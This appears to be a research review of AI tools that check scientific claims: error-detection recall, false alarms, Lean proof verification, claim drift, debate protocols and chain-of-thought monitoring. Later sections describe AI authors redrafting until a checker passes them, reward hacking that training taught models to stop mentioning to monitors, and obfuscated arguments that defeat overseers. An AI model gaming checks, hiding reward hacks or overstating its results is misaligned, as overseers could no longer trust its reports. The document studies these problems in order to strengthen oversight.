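| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37 / 44 | 53 / 66 | 53 / 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 / 64 | 69 / 76 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code | 29 / 34 | 53 / 67 | 61 / 73 |

With the one-sentence prompt, the three models differed by about 50 percentage points. Telling a model which errors to look for achieved much of the possible improvement, and for GPT-5.5 in astrophysics the shorter list worked better than the full instructions. Someone who asks a chatbot to "review this paper" may therefore conclude that AI cannot find errors, when it would have found many of them with a slightly longer request.

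The prompt may also help explain why the same model finds many errors in one study and almost none in another. With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only one of 42 planted mathematical errors in astrophysics papers. In the test by Jayaram and colleagues, a single call to the same model found 16 of 29 real errors. They asked for a detailed report of errors. The errors in their test had also forced authors to correct or retract papers, so they were probably more conspicuous than a wrong sign in a minor term.

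Access to tools helped only when the system used them. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read the astrophysics papers and replied without writing any code, and it found fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did in a single call. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and found more of the errors in numbers and mathematics than the single call did. It could also have fetched cited papers but never did. Skepthical has to fetch them, which probably explains its lead on citation errors in astrophysics.

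Even Skepthical missed more than half of those citation errors, mainly because it never selected the affected claims for checking. It examines at most ten important citations per paper at first, then up to three suspicious ones. Its separate check of numbers had the same weakness. A better verifier would not fix these failures because they occur during claim extraction.

Skepthical's overall lead is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 69% of the astrophysics errors and Skepthical found 71%, a difference that could easily be chance. Skepthical makes many more model calls, and its use of three companies' models may account for part of its success. At the low end, two small models that other researchers had trained on paper reviews or error detection found fewer than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, their own field.

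### False alarms on clean papers

High recall is of little use without a measure of false alarms, but few studies include one. Zubeldia and colleagues compared their benchmark with 11 earlier systems and benchmarks, and only Dycke and Gurevych's included a full test on clean papers. FLAWS, another benchmark of planted errors, also lacked one. *SciReview* did count false alarms, and GPT-5.4's score fell sharply when a single one disqualified an attempt.

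Zubeldia and colleagues report that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags raised on their clean papers were clearly false. They call this share the false-positive rate, but it does not measure how many sound papers or claims a system wrongly flags. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, an average of seven per paper, and three of them (2.8%) were clearly false. Most of the others pointed to issues that the judges confirmed or could not settle, so the "clean" papers were not entirely clean. A journal that rejected every paper that Skepthical flagged might have to reject almost all of its submissions.

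Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. The judges considered 30% of them clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Castillo-Ramirez, by contrast, found all five of five flags correct, but those were about pure mathematics, where a counterexample can prove a claim false, and came from a newer model.

Prompts that raised recall sometimes also raised the share of flags that were false. In astrophysics, the false share for the three single models was between 1% and 9% with the one-sentence prompt, between 17% and 27% with the 471-word prompt, and between 3% and 6% with the full instructions. In machine learning, both longer prompts raised the false share for all three models. GPT-5.5 made fewer false flags with the full instructions than with the one-sentence prompt (nine instead of 12), but its false share still rose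 because it made about half as many flags overall. A developer who chose a prompt by recall alone could easily pick one that wastes reviewers' time on false flags.

These false-alarm figures are less certain than the detection rates. The models that judged whether a system had found an error agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.90. Their correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58 when they judged whether a general criticism of a clean paper was false, and nobody compared those verdicts with a person's. The researchers also used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge every system's mathematical flags, which could favour Skepthical if the module repeated its own mistakes.

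### When most papers are sound

Even a fairly accurate checker can produce more false alarms than true ones if serious errors are rare. For example, if 60 of 1,000 papers contained a serious error, a checker that flagged 80% of those papers and 10% of the rest would correctly flag 48 papers and wrongly flag 94.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major error | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| No major error | 94 | 846 | 940 |
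| Total | 142 | 858 | 1,000 |

Of the flagged papers, 34% contain a major error, compared with 6% of all papers and about 1.4% of unflagged papers. The flags are therefore a good guide to which papers to read first, but an editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject about two sound papers for every one with a major error.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
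|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 48 | 94 | 34% |
| Recall rises from 80% to 99% | 59 | 94 | 39% |
| False-positive rate falls from 10% to 2% | 48 | 19 | 72% |
| 200 papers have major errors instead of 60 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Near-perfect recall, like that reported for Claude Opus 5.5 on medical papers, would barely change the precision, while cutting false alarms would more than double it. Most published tests measure recall and omit the figure an editor most needs when deciding whether to trust a flag.

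If AI-written papers contain major errors more often than human-written ones, a checker's flags will be right more often on them, even if the checker itself is no better. But it will also miss more errors. In the last row, which illustrates this case, the checker misses 40 bad papers instead of 12, and an unflagged paper has a 5.3% chance of containing a major error.

A false-positive rate of 10% per paper also requires a much lower rate per claim. If a paper has 50 sound claims and the checker's mistakes are independent, the checker can wrongly flag only about one claim in 500 (1 − 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.2%). In practice, a checker would rank its flags and report only those serious enough to threaten the main conclusion. It would also need to judge severity well, but many benchmarks give the same credit for a typo as for a fatal flaw, or include only one kind of error.

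Whether 94 false alarms are too many depends on how long each takes to dismiss. If a reviewer needs an hour for each of the 142 flagged papers, checking them takes 142 hours. Reading all 1,000 papers carefully, at a day each, would take about 8,000 hours. Flagging saves a lot of time if each flag comes with a counterexample or a calculation that the reviewer can repeat. It saves much less if the flag is a vague doubt about the reasoning, because the reviewer may have to work through the whole argument to find out whether the doubt is justified.

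## Checks done by running code or a proof checker

A mechanical check tests a claim by running code, computer algebra or a proof checker instead of relying on a model's judgement. For example, when Claude Code wrote and ran its own scripts, it found more of the errors that researchers had planted in numbers and mathematics.

Mechanical checks reduce how much a person has to take on trust. A person who relies on a language model to approve a proof has to trust that the model assessed it correctly. With a proof checker, the person only has to trust the checker and know exactly which statement it checked, even if the proof came from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted.

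### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean is a widely used one, and its kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and theorems it has already accepted. The author must supply every step, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious. Most projects build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that human experts have checked.

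Authors can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept the missing step without proof. A reader can find such gaps by having Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. A complete proof should depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A complete proof can still prove the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The table shows three attempts to write it in Lean, where ℕ means the whole numbers from 0 upwards and an arrow means "implies".

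| Formal statement | What is wrong with it | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | It allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. | No, because it is false |
| `∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | Nothing | Yes, with enormous effort |
| `∀ a b c n : ℕ, a < 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | No whole number in ℕ is below 0, so it covers no cases. | Yes, in one line |

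The first row comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. People would discover its mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. The mistake in the third row, a single mistyped symbol, is more dangerous because Lean would accept a trivial proof of the resulting statement. Someone told only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could believe that the author had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

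The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean cannot check whether a statement is the intended one. It recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone trustworthy first writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions, and can check the proof with several independently written kernels. This stops an author from changing what a symbol means, but comparator would not catch a mistake in the trusted file.

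The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that could have let a malicious author prove a false statement (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). They fixed three more in September after AI systems searched for weaknesses (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). Checking a proof with several kernels reduces the risk because every kernel would have to accept a false proof for it to pass.

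### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had already published a proof in 1995, which Anthropic notes was 129 pages long and took months to verify. He had announced an earlier version in 1993, which was checked intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap.

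The Lean proof has about 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the statements of the roughly 29,500 other theorems in the proof, but a person can believe the final result without trusting any of these. An agent's wrong definition of an advanced concept could not have weakened the final statement, because that statement involves only whole numbers and their powers.

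Agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, but these reviews could be wrong. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning through a particular case. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so the faulty review could have wasted the agents' time but could not have compromised the theorem.

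Prove2Me, the platform the agents used, checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. If theorem A relies on B and B relies on A, both pass these checks even though neither has been proved. The Anthropic team therefore recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the whole proof as a single project. They also checked the proof with comparator and with a second kernel written independently in another programming language, and both accepted it.

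Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof, but the first attempt to compile it ran out of memory. In a post on Xena, Buzzard describes declining to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. The first failure was not evidence against the proof, because the check never finished. Software versions also matter, since 26% of the proof files had to change after one upgrade of Lean and Mathlib.

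The proof shows that the theorem is true but does little to explain why. It has no comments and, according to its documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. Many of its intermediate results are narrower than the famous theorems they are named after. For instance, it proves Ribet's theorem only in the special case the argument needs. Anyone reusing that result would first have to read its formal statement.

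### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, so hardly anyone could check it all.

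The company Axiom Math announced a Lean version in October 2026. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but in 34 places the new proof had to depart notably from the published one. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports finding an issue in a published argument for that theorem and proving it by another route.

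Lean can show that a step does not follow as written, but people have to decide whether the cause is a misprint, a condition the author took for granted or a real gap. Axiom is preparing its list of errors in consultation with group theorists whose work the classification depends on.

The theorem's statement is also much harder to check than Fermat's. It has to define every group on the list, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups, and Mathlib lacks definitions for most of these. An AI-written library supplies them, and the statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 of its lines. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November 2026 that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic-group definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

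That evidence is better at ruling out a definition that describes the wrong group than one that is too loose. If a definition described the wrong group, a real simple group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. If a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true and might even be easier to prove, so a person would have to read the definitions to notice the mistake.

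### Papers that come with formal proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches. But OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code for every paper states the main theorem, and according to Buzzard's post on Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 (13%) does not.

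One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code corresponds to Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. A claim checker that reported "Lean code compiles" beside this paper would be correct, but most readers would think it meant that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

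To avoid this, the checker has to match the claim in the paper with the statement in the code, which brings back the difficulties of claim extraction. A missing condition can change the meaning of a formal statement just as it can change an English one. A Lean expert can usually compare the two quickly if the statement is short and Mathlib already defines its terms. But a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions before anyone attempts a proof.

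### Rerunning empirical research

Outside mathematics, the nearest thing to a proof checker is a program that repeats a study's calculations. Given the original data, code and random seeds, it can test whether the code produces the numbers in the paper. It can also recompute figures from a table, for example by calculating the relative risk of death in the heart-drug trial from the numbers of deaths and patients in each group.

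A rerun repeats any mistake in the data. If someone had swapped the labels for drug and placebo, the code would produce the same wrong answer every time. A rerun also can't show whether a comparison was fair or whether its result applies to other patients. The pilot study of the heart drugs could have been reproduced exactly and still been too small to reveal the extra deaths.

Automated experiments still need interpretation. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny focused on how the system had identified its products, because the claim of success depended on those identifications. Their survey also covers nine systems that ran research in a closed loop. In seven, the check inside the loop was only a mechanical rerun, and the one system with an externally validated check predates language-model agents.

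AI systems might take over the job of comparing a paper with its code and data. REPRO-Bench tests whether they can judge the reproducibility of social science papers this way. Ma cites its results, along with those on finding errors in whole papers, as evidence that automated verification is still weak. Ma also notes that running the code exposes failures that reviewers miss when they only read the paper. Both can be true, because running a program is mechanical, but someone still has to decide which output corresponds to which claim and whether a discrepancy matters.

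### When claims drift from the experiment

An AI system that does research may change its method several times before writing the paper, and the paper may describe a method it never tested. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, call such a mismatch "claim drift". They distinguish three links that can break:

- **From evidence to idea.** A source found something under particular conditions, and the paper cites it as general support for a design.
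- **From idea to implementation.** The program that ran is not the method the paper describes.
- **From experiment to claim.** The conclusion goes beyond what the experiments tested.

A change of method is drift only if the paper's claims don't change with it. In one project, an AI system set out to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions. The first version of the program replaced the model instead, and its average error was 1.723, compared with 1.588 for the original. If the paper had presented this result as a test of the corrections, readers would have concluded that the corrections increased the error, even though that version never tried them. Later versions restored the original model, and the last one reduced the error to 1.556.

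Wang and colleagues' system, XCIENTIST, tries to prevent drift by keeping records. It stores the passage behind each idea, tracks every change to the design, and specifies in advance which code, comparisons and outputs a claim will need. After writing one report, it ran a simple mechanical check that compared the scores in the text with the experimental data.

The researchers then audited claims by XCIENTIST and three other AI research systems in three areas of computer science. They labelled each claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable, and reported a combined rate:

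audit claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / all claims audited

The rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% for XCIENTIST, depending on the area and the type of link, and from 10% to 100% for the others. Most of this difference came from missing records rather than confirmed mismatches. An AI model with web access later searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims, and the table shows the counts before and after. A claim counts more than once if the audit checked more than one of its links.

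| System | Links checked | Drifted at first | Unverifiable at first | Drifted after wider search | Unverifiable after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 | 7 |

About 1% of XCIENTIST's links had drifted when the wider search was included, compared with 8% to 19% for the other three systems. Poor records had therefore hidden most of the drift in those three. The comparison is not neutral, because XCIENTIST's developers ran the audit and each system made different claims. They did not test which part of XCIENTIST caused the difference.

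People reviewed 20 of the records and kept the automated label for 14 (70%). They changed five from unverifiable to supported after finding missing run records or results, and one from drifted to supported because they read the claim's attribution to earlier work more narrowly. All six changes favoured the AI-written claim. The reviewers could look for evidence that the automated audit did not have, so the 70% does not measure how often human and automated labels would match given the same evidence.

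Two of the 20 records show how far a mechanical check could go. In the first, AI-Scientist-v2 claimed that a training technique called loss balancing slightly helped on one heat-flow problem and did harm on two others. Its own results showed the reverse:

| Problem | Error with loss balancing | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional heat | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| Two-dimensional heat | 1.199 | 1.276 |
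| PINNACLE heat | 1.001 | 1.573 |

Lower errors are better, so a short script could have caught this mistake by comparing the two columns, if the records showed which runs used the technique.

The second mistake was XCIENTIST's claim that one component of its model was essential because performance collapsed without it. The experiment skipped the component's training but left its untrained or frozen output in the final prediction, so the component was never removed. The experiment also changed another part of the model. Rerunning the code would have produced the same collapse and seemed to confirm the claim. To find the error, a reviewer had to understand what a valid test of the claim required.

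A third record combined a mathematical claim with an empirical one. AI-Scientist-v2 wrote that its method satisfied certain boundary conditions exactly, and the formula in its code did. But the results pointed to different versions of the code, and neither the audit nor the human reviewers could determine which version had produced them. A proof about the formula would not have shown whether the experiment used it. In another case, reviewers resolved the same uncertainty by comparing digital fingerprints of the code. This mechanical check was possible only because the system had saved the fingerprints.

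### Which parts of an argument a machine can check

| Part of the argument | Mechanical check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement and definitions match the claim |
| A calculation from reported numbers | Repeat the calculation | Whether the numbers are right and the calculation is appropriate |
| A result from a computer experiment | Rerun the saved code with the same data and seeds | Whether the experiment tests the claim |
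| A result from a laboratory or clinical study | Rerun the analysis | Whether the researchers collected sound data and made a fair comparison |
| A causal explanation or general conclusion | Only the calculations behind it | Whether the evidence justifies it |

Mathematics differs from the other rows because a proof checker tests every step from the premises to the conclusion. If a proof needs a condition that the author left out, Lean rejects it until someone proves the condition or states it as an assumption. Lean exposed the missing conditions in the classification this way.

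In empirical science, a proof checker can force an author to state an assumption but cannot test it. Lean would accept the heart-drug argument once the author added the missing premise, and only a trial could show that the premise was false.

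## Arguments selected to pass the checker

Most benchmarks test a claim checker on errors that were not chosen to evade it. Authors who know their work will be checked have a reason to look for arguments that pass. The checker may then miss a far larger share of errors than it did on the benchmark.

### From honest mistakes to selected arguments

Some false arguments contain an honest mistake, such as a minus sign dropped between two lines of a calculation. A checker's chance of catching such a mistake should be close to its recall on similar errors in a benchmark.

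A persuasive mistake is harder to catch because whatever convinced the author also tends to convince readers. Nobody designed the heart-drug argument to mislead, but doctors accepted it because both stated premises were true and the missing step seemed obvious.

Some arguments reach the reader because they passed the checker. An author might generate 20 drafts and submit one that draws no flags. Training can apply the same selection on a much larger scale. If a developer rewards a model for arguments that the checker approves, the model learns to write more of them. Neither process requires an intention to deceive. An AI agent told to revise a paper until the checker raises no flags will stop at the first version that passes, even if it only reworded the error.

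### What repeated attempts do to an error rate

If a checker passes a false argument with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent drafts passes is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows this chance for three checkers.

| Chance that one false draft passes | 1 draft | 5 drafts | 20 drafts | 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
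| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Selection also makes a pass weaker evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose that 100 authors defend true conclusions and 100 defend false ones, and that the checker passes 90% of sound drafts and 10% of false ones. If everyone submits one draft, 90 sound arguments and 10 false ones pass, so a reader who trusts a pass is wrong 10% of the time. If everyone submits up to 20 drafts, stopping when one passes, nearly all the sound arguments and about 88 false ones pass, and the reader is wrong 47% of the time.

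These figures assume that the checker's mistakes on different drafts are independent. If all 20 drafts rest on the same false premise and the checker recognises it every time, rewording will not help. But an author who sees the flags can do better than chance, because each flag shows what to change. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that people can also deliberately manipulate AI reviewers.

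### When author and checker share blind spots

An AI author often checks its own work before submitting it. Suppose 100 papers each contain one error, and the author corrects 80 of them. A checker with 80% recall, whose misses are unrelated to the author's, would catch about 16 of the remaining 20. A checker built on the same model as the author could have the same benchmark score but catch almost none, because the remaining errors are the ones that model overlooks.

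Experiments suggest that models overlook one another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used leading models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right when it made the same mistake. The overestimate was largest for models from the judge's own company or family.

A model can be worse at recognizing improvements that it could not have made itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared answers written with and without user feedback. It preferred the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could have made the improvement itself, but only 72.2% of the time where it could not.

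Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of nine AI judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had about 2.18 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On about half of these items, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction". A claim checker would display those as false alarms, so an author looking for false arguments that pass could use only some of these errors.

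Studies conflict on whether an overseer should use models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and that more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. Even a different kind of software may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised decision-making models it tested. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the answers.

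Other blind spots come from missing information and are easier to remove. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged a bad answer once the researchers also showed it three source passages.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A checker may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument even if it shares none of the author's blind spots. Researchers discovered this problem while studying debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

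Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) studied a version of debate in which the debaters break a claim into smaller claims, choose one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can settle. Their paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gives the example of an AI system defending a large program that it wrote. Its opponent disputes one function, then one line of that function, and finally which version of a software library the program uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

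This works only if the honest debater knows which part to dispute. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described what they called obfuscated arguments, where it does not. Their case has six premises:

1. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is false.
2. A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument fail.
3. The argument is so long that checking steps at random would probably miss the flaws.
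4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
5. Some honest arguments look the same. They are also long and would fail if a few steps were wrong, and a dishonest critic can claim that they contain a flaw somewhere.
6. The honest debater cannot convince the judge that a critic would have found a flaw if there were one.

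If all six hold, an honest argument and a dishonest one look the same to the judge. Each is long, and one side says it is probably sound while the other says it probably contains an error. Any step the judge examines will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater could divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could identify it would have made substantial progress toward factoring the number.

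They doubted that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the quick test. They were more worried by debates between people on physics questions, such as how a ball on a string moves. For every question they studied, they thought a debater could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer that looked like an honest one. Honest arguments were also long, and two had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out.

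### How doubt builds up over many steps

In a long argument, small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The table shows the chance that all 50 steps of an argument are right if errors are independent.

| Confidence in each step | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 96% | 13% |

A claim checker that was 99% sure of each step in a 50-step argument could mark every step "supported" when the conclusion had only a 61% chance of following. In the physics debates, the two sides were sometimes as close as 100% and 96% on a single claim. Barnes and Christiano observe that a judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater, which they think is probably unreasonable to expect.

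With 99% confidence in each of 50 steps, the chance that all 50 are right could be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the errors are related. RSA-2048 is an extreme case, because any one range almost certainly contains no factor, yet at least one of the ranges must contain one.

Spot checks give little protection. If one step in a 50-step argument is wrong, a person who examines five steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

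*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the primary way debate could fail to give the answer a full examination would give. But the direct evidence comes from people debating a few physics questions, so it does not show how often AI systems trained to win debates, or to satisfy a claim checker, would produce such arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

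Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the critic has to do. In their protocol, the critic no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The prover answers a question and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, separately and in combination.
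4. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, the prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities and loses points for getting it wrong. The estimator's score is the reverse.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion, because it can tell that one is false and so gives all ten together no chance of being true. To win points, the prover has to show that one of the 90% estimates is wrong.

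In a simplified game where a person immediately judges the chosen subclaim, the prover might pick one at random and say that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 points the nine times out of ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 points the one time it is false. On average the prover gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both sides.

The protocol has a cost for honest provers. A dishonest estimator could assign slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims, which together would sink a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover has a stable way to break the claim down. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, stability limits the effect on the conclusion:

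chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

An argument with a small ρ is robust. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and someone claims that most studies support it. To overturn the claim, critical flaws would have to reverse a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter were chosen at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being reversed and the claim would certainly fail, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a chain of 50 steps has a ρ of 50. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 2% chance of being wrong, but the chain certainly fails.

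The example also shows that the choice of claim to debate matters a lot. The claim that most studies support a drug can be stable even if the drug does not work, because all the studies might share a bias.

The result depends on other assumptions too:

- **An able prover.** When the prover is honest, it must be able to answer every subclaim that could come up.
- **Few subclaims per round.** The bound on the estimator's computing needs includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten.
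- **Reliable human judgement.** A person settles the last subclaim, and the proof does not cover systematic human errors.
- **Successful training.** The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but developers would have to find one by training.

When no stable breakdown exists, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting the argument, even if both sides know it is sound. For an overseer, rejecting a sound argument is safer than accepting a flawed one, but this rules out many long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might send mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and use debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

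The guarantee also applies to average results over many questions, not to the verdict on any single one. In a July 2026 revision, the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint and wrote that the protocol "mitigates" the problem. Experiments still have to show whether the idea works with language models.

### What debate experiments have found

Experiments have mostly tested simpler debates, in which AI systems argue and a judge chooses an answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers recorded judges' beliefs before the debate to avoid crediting it for answers the judges already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a difference that chance would rarely produce, but they were still wrong more than four times in ten.

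The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that fall could be due to chance.

Debate seems most useful when the debaters know something the judge does not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that without such a gap, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. A person overseeing an AI-written paper usually has less information than the system that wrote it, which makes this a more favourable case for debate.

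*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate in training, where a weaker judge decides whether a stronger model's answer deserves a reward. It also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but success in every game fell as the AI system became stronger.

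Honest debaters may have some natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect named in its title, but its experiment used subjective questions with no correct answers. A model that sincerely believes something false would also have this advantage.

### When training hides the problem

*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, gives a direct example of what happens when training penalises the signs of a problem. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the task. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs of a shortcut. The researchers found that such a monitor caught reward hacking much better than one given only the model's actions and outputs.

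Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training put pressure on this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
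| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only mentions would have concluded that hacking fell by more than half, but it probably increased. If the features in the first row track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start.

A comparable run without this pressure gives some evidence about the cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in it.

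The run in the table was small and did not involve scientific papers, so its figures do not predict how fast a claim checker would become less useful. But a checker that reads a paper for signs of error resembles a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Penalizing flagged limitations could teach an AI author to stop mentioning them, which would make the paper harder to check.

### Possible remedies

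If two checkers each pass 10% of false arguments and their mistakes are independent, both will pass only 1%. If their mistakes have the correlation of 0.391 found among the nine AI judges, both will pass about 4.5%. If 20 false arguments are drafted independently, the chance that at least one passes both checkers is about 18% with independent mistakes and 60% with correlated ones. A second checker helps in both cases, but an overseer who assumed independence would greatly underestimate the risk.

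*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel of judges cannot by itself reveal an error that every judge accepts. Checks that use different evidence are more promising, because a proof checker, a rerun of the data analysis or a new experiment can contradict an argument that every language model accepts.

**Withheld checks.** A developer can let AI authors use one checker and keep another for auditing a random sample of their papers. If the visible checker flags fewer papers over time while the hidden one flags as many as before, the authors have probably learned to pass the visible checker without correcting their errors. This test works only if the hidden checker can detect errors that the visible one misses.

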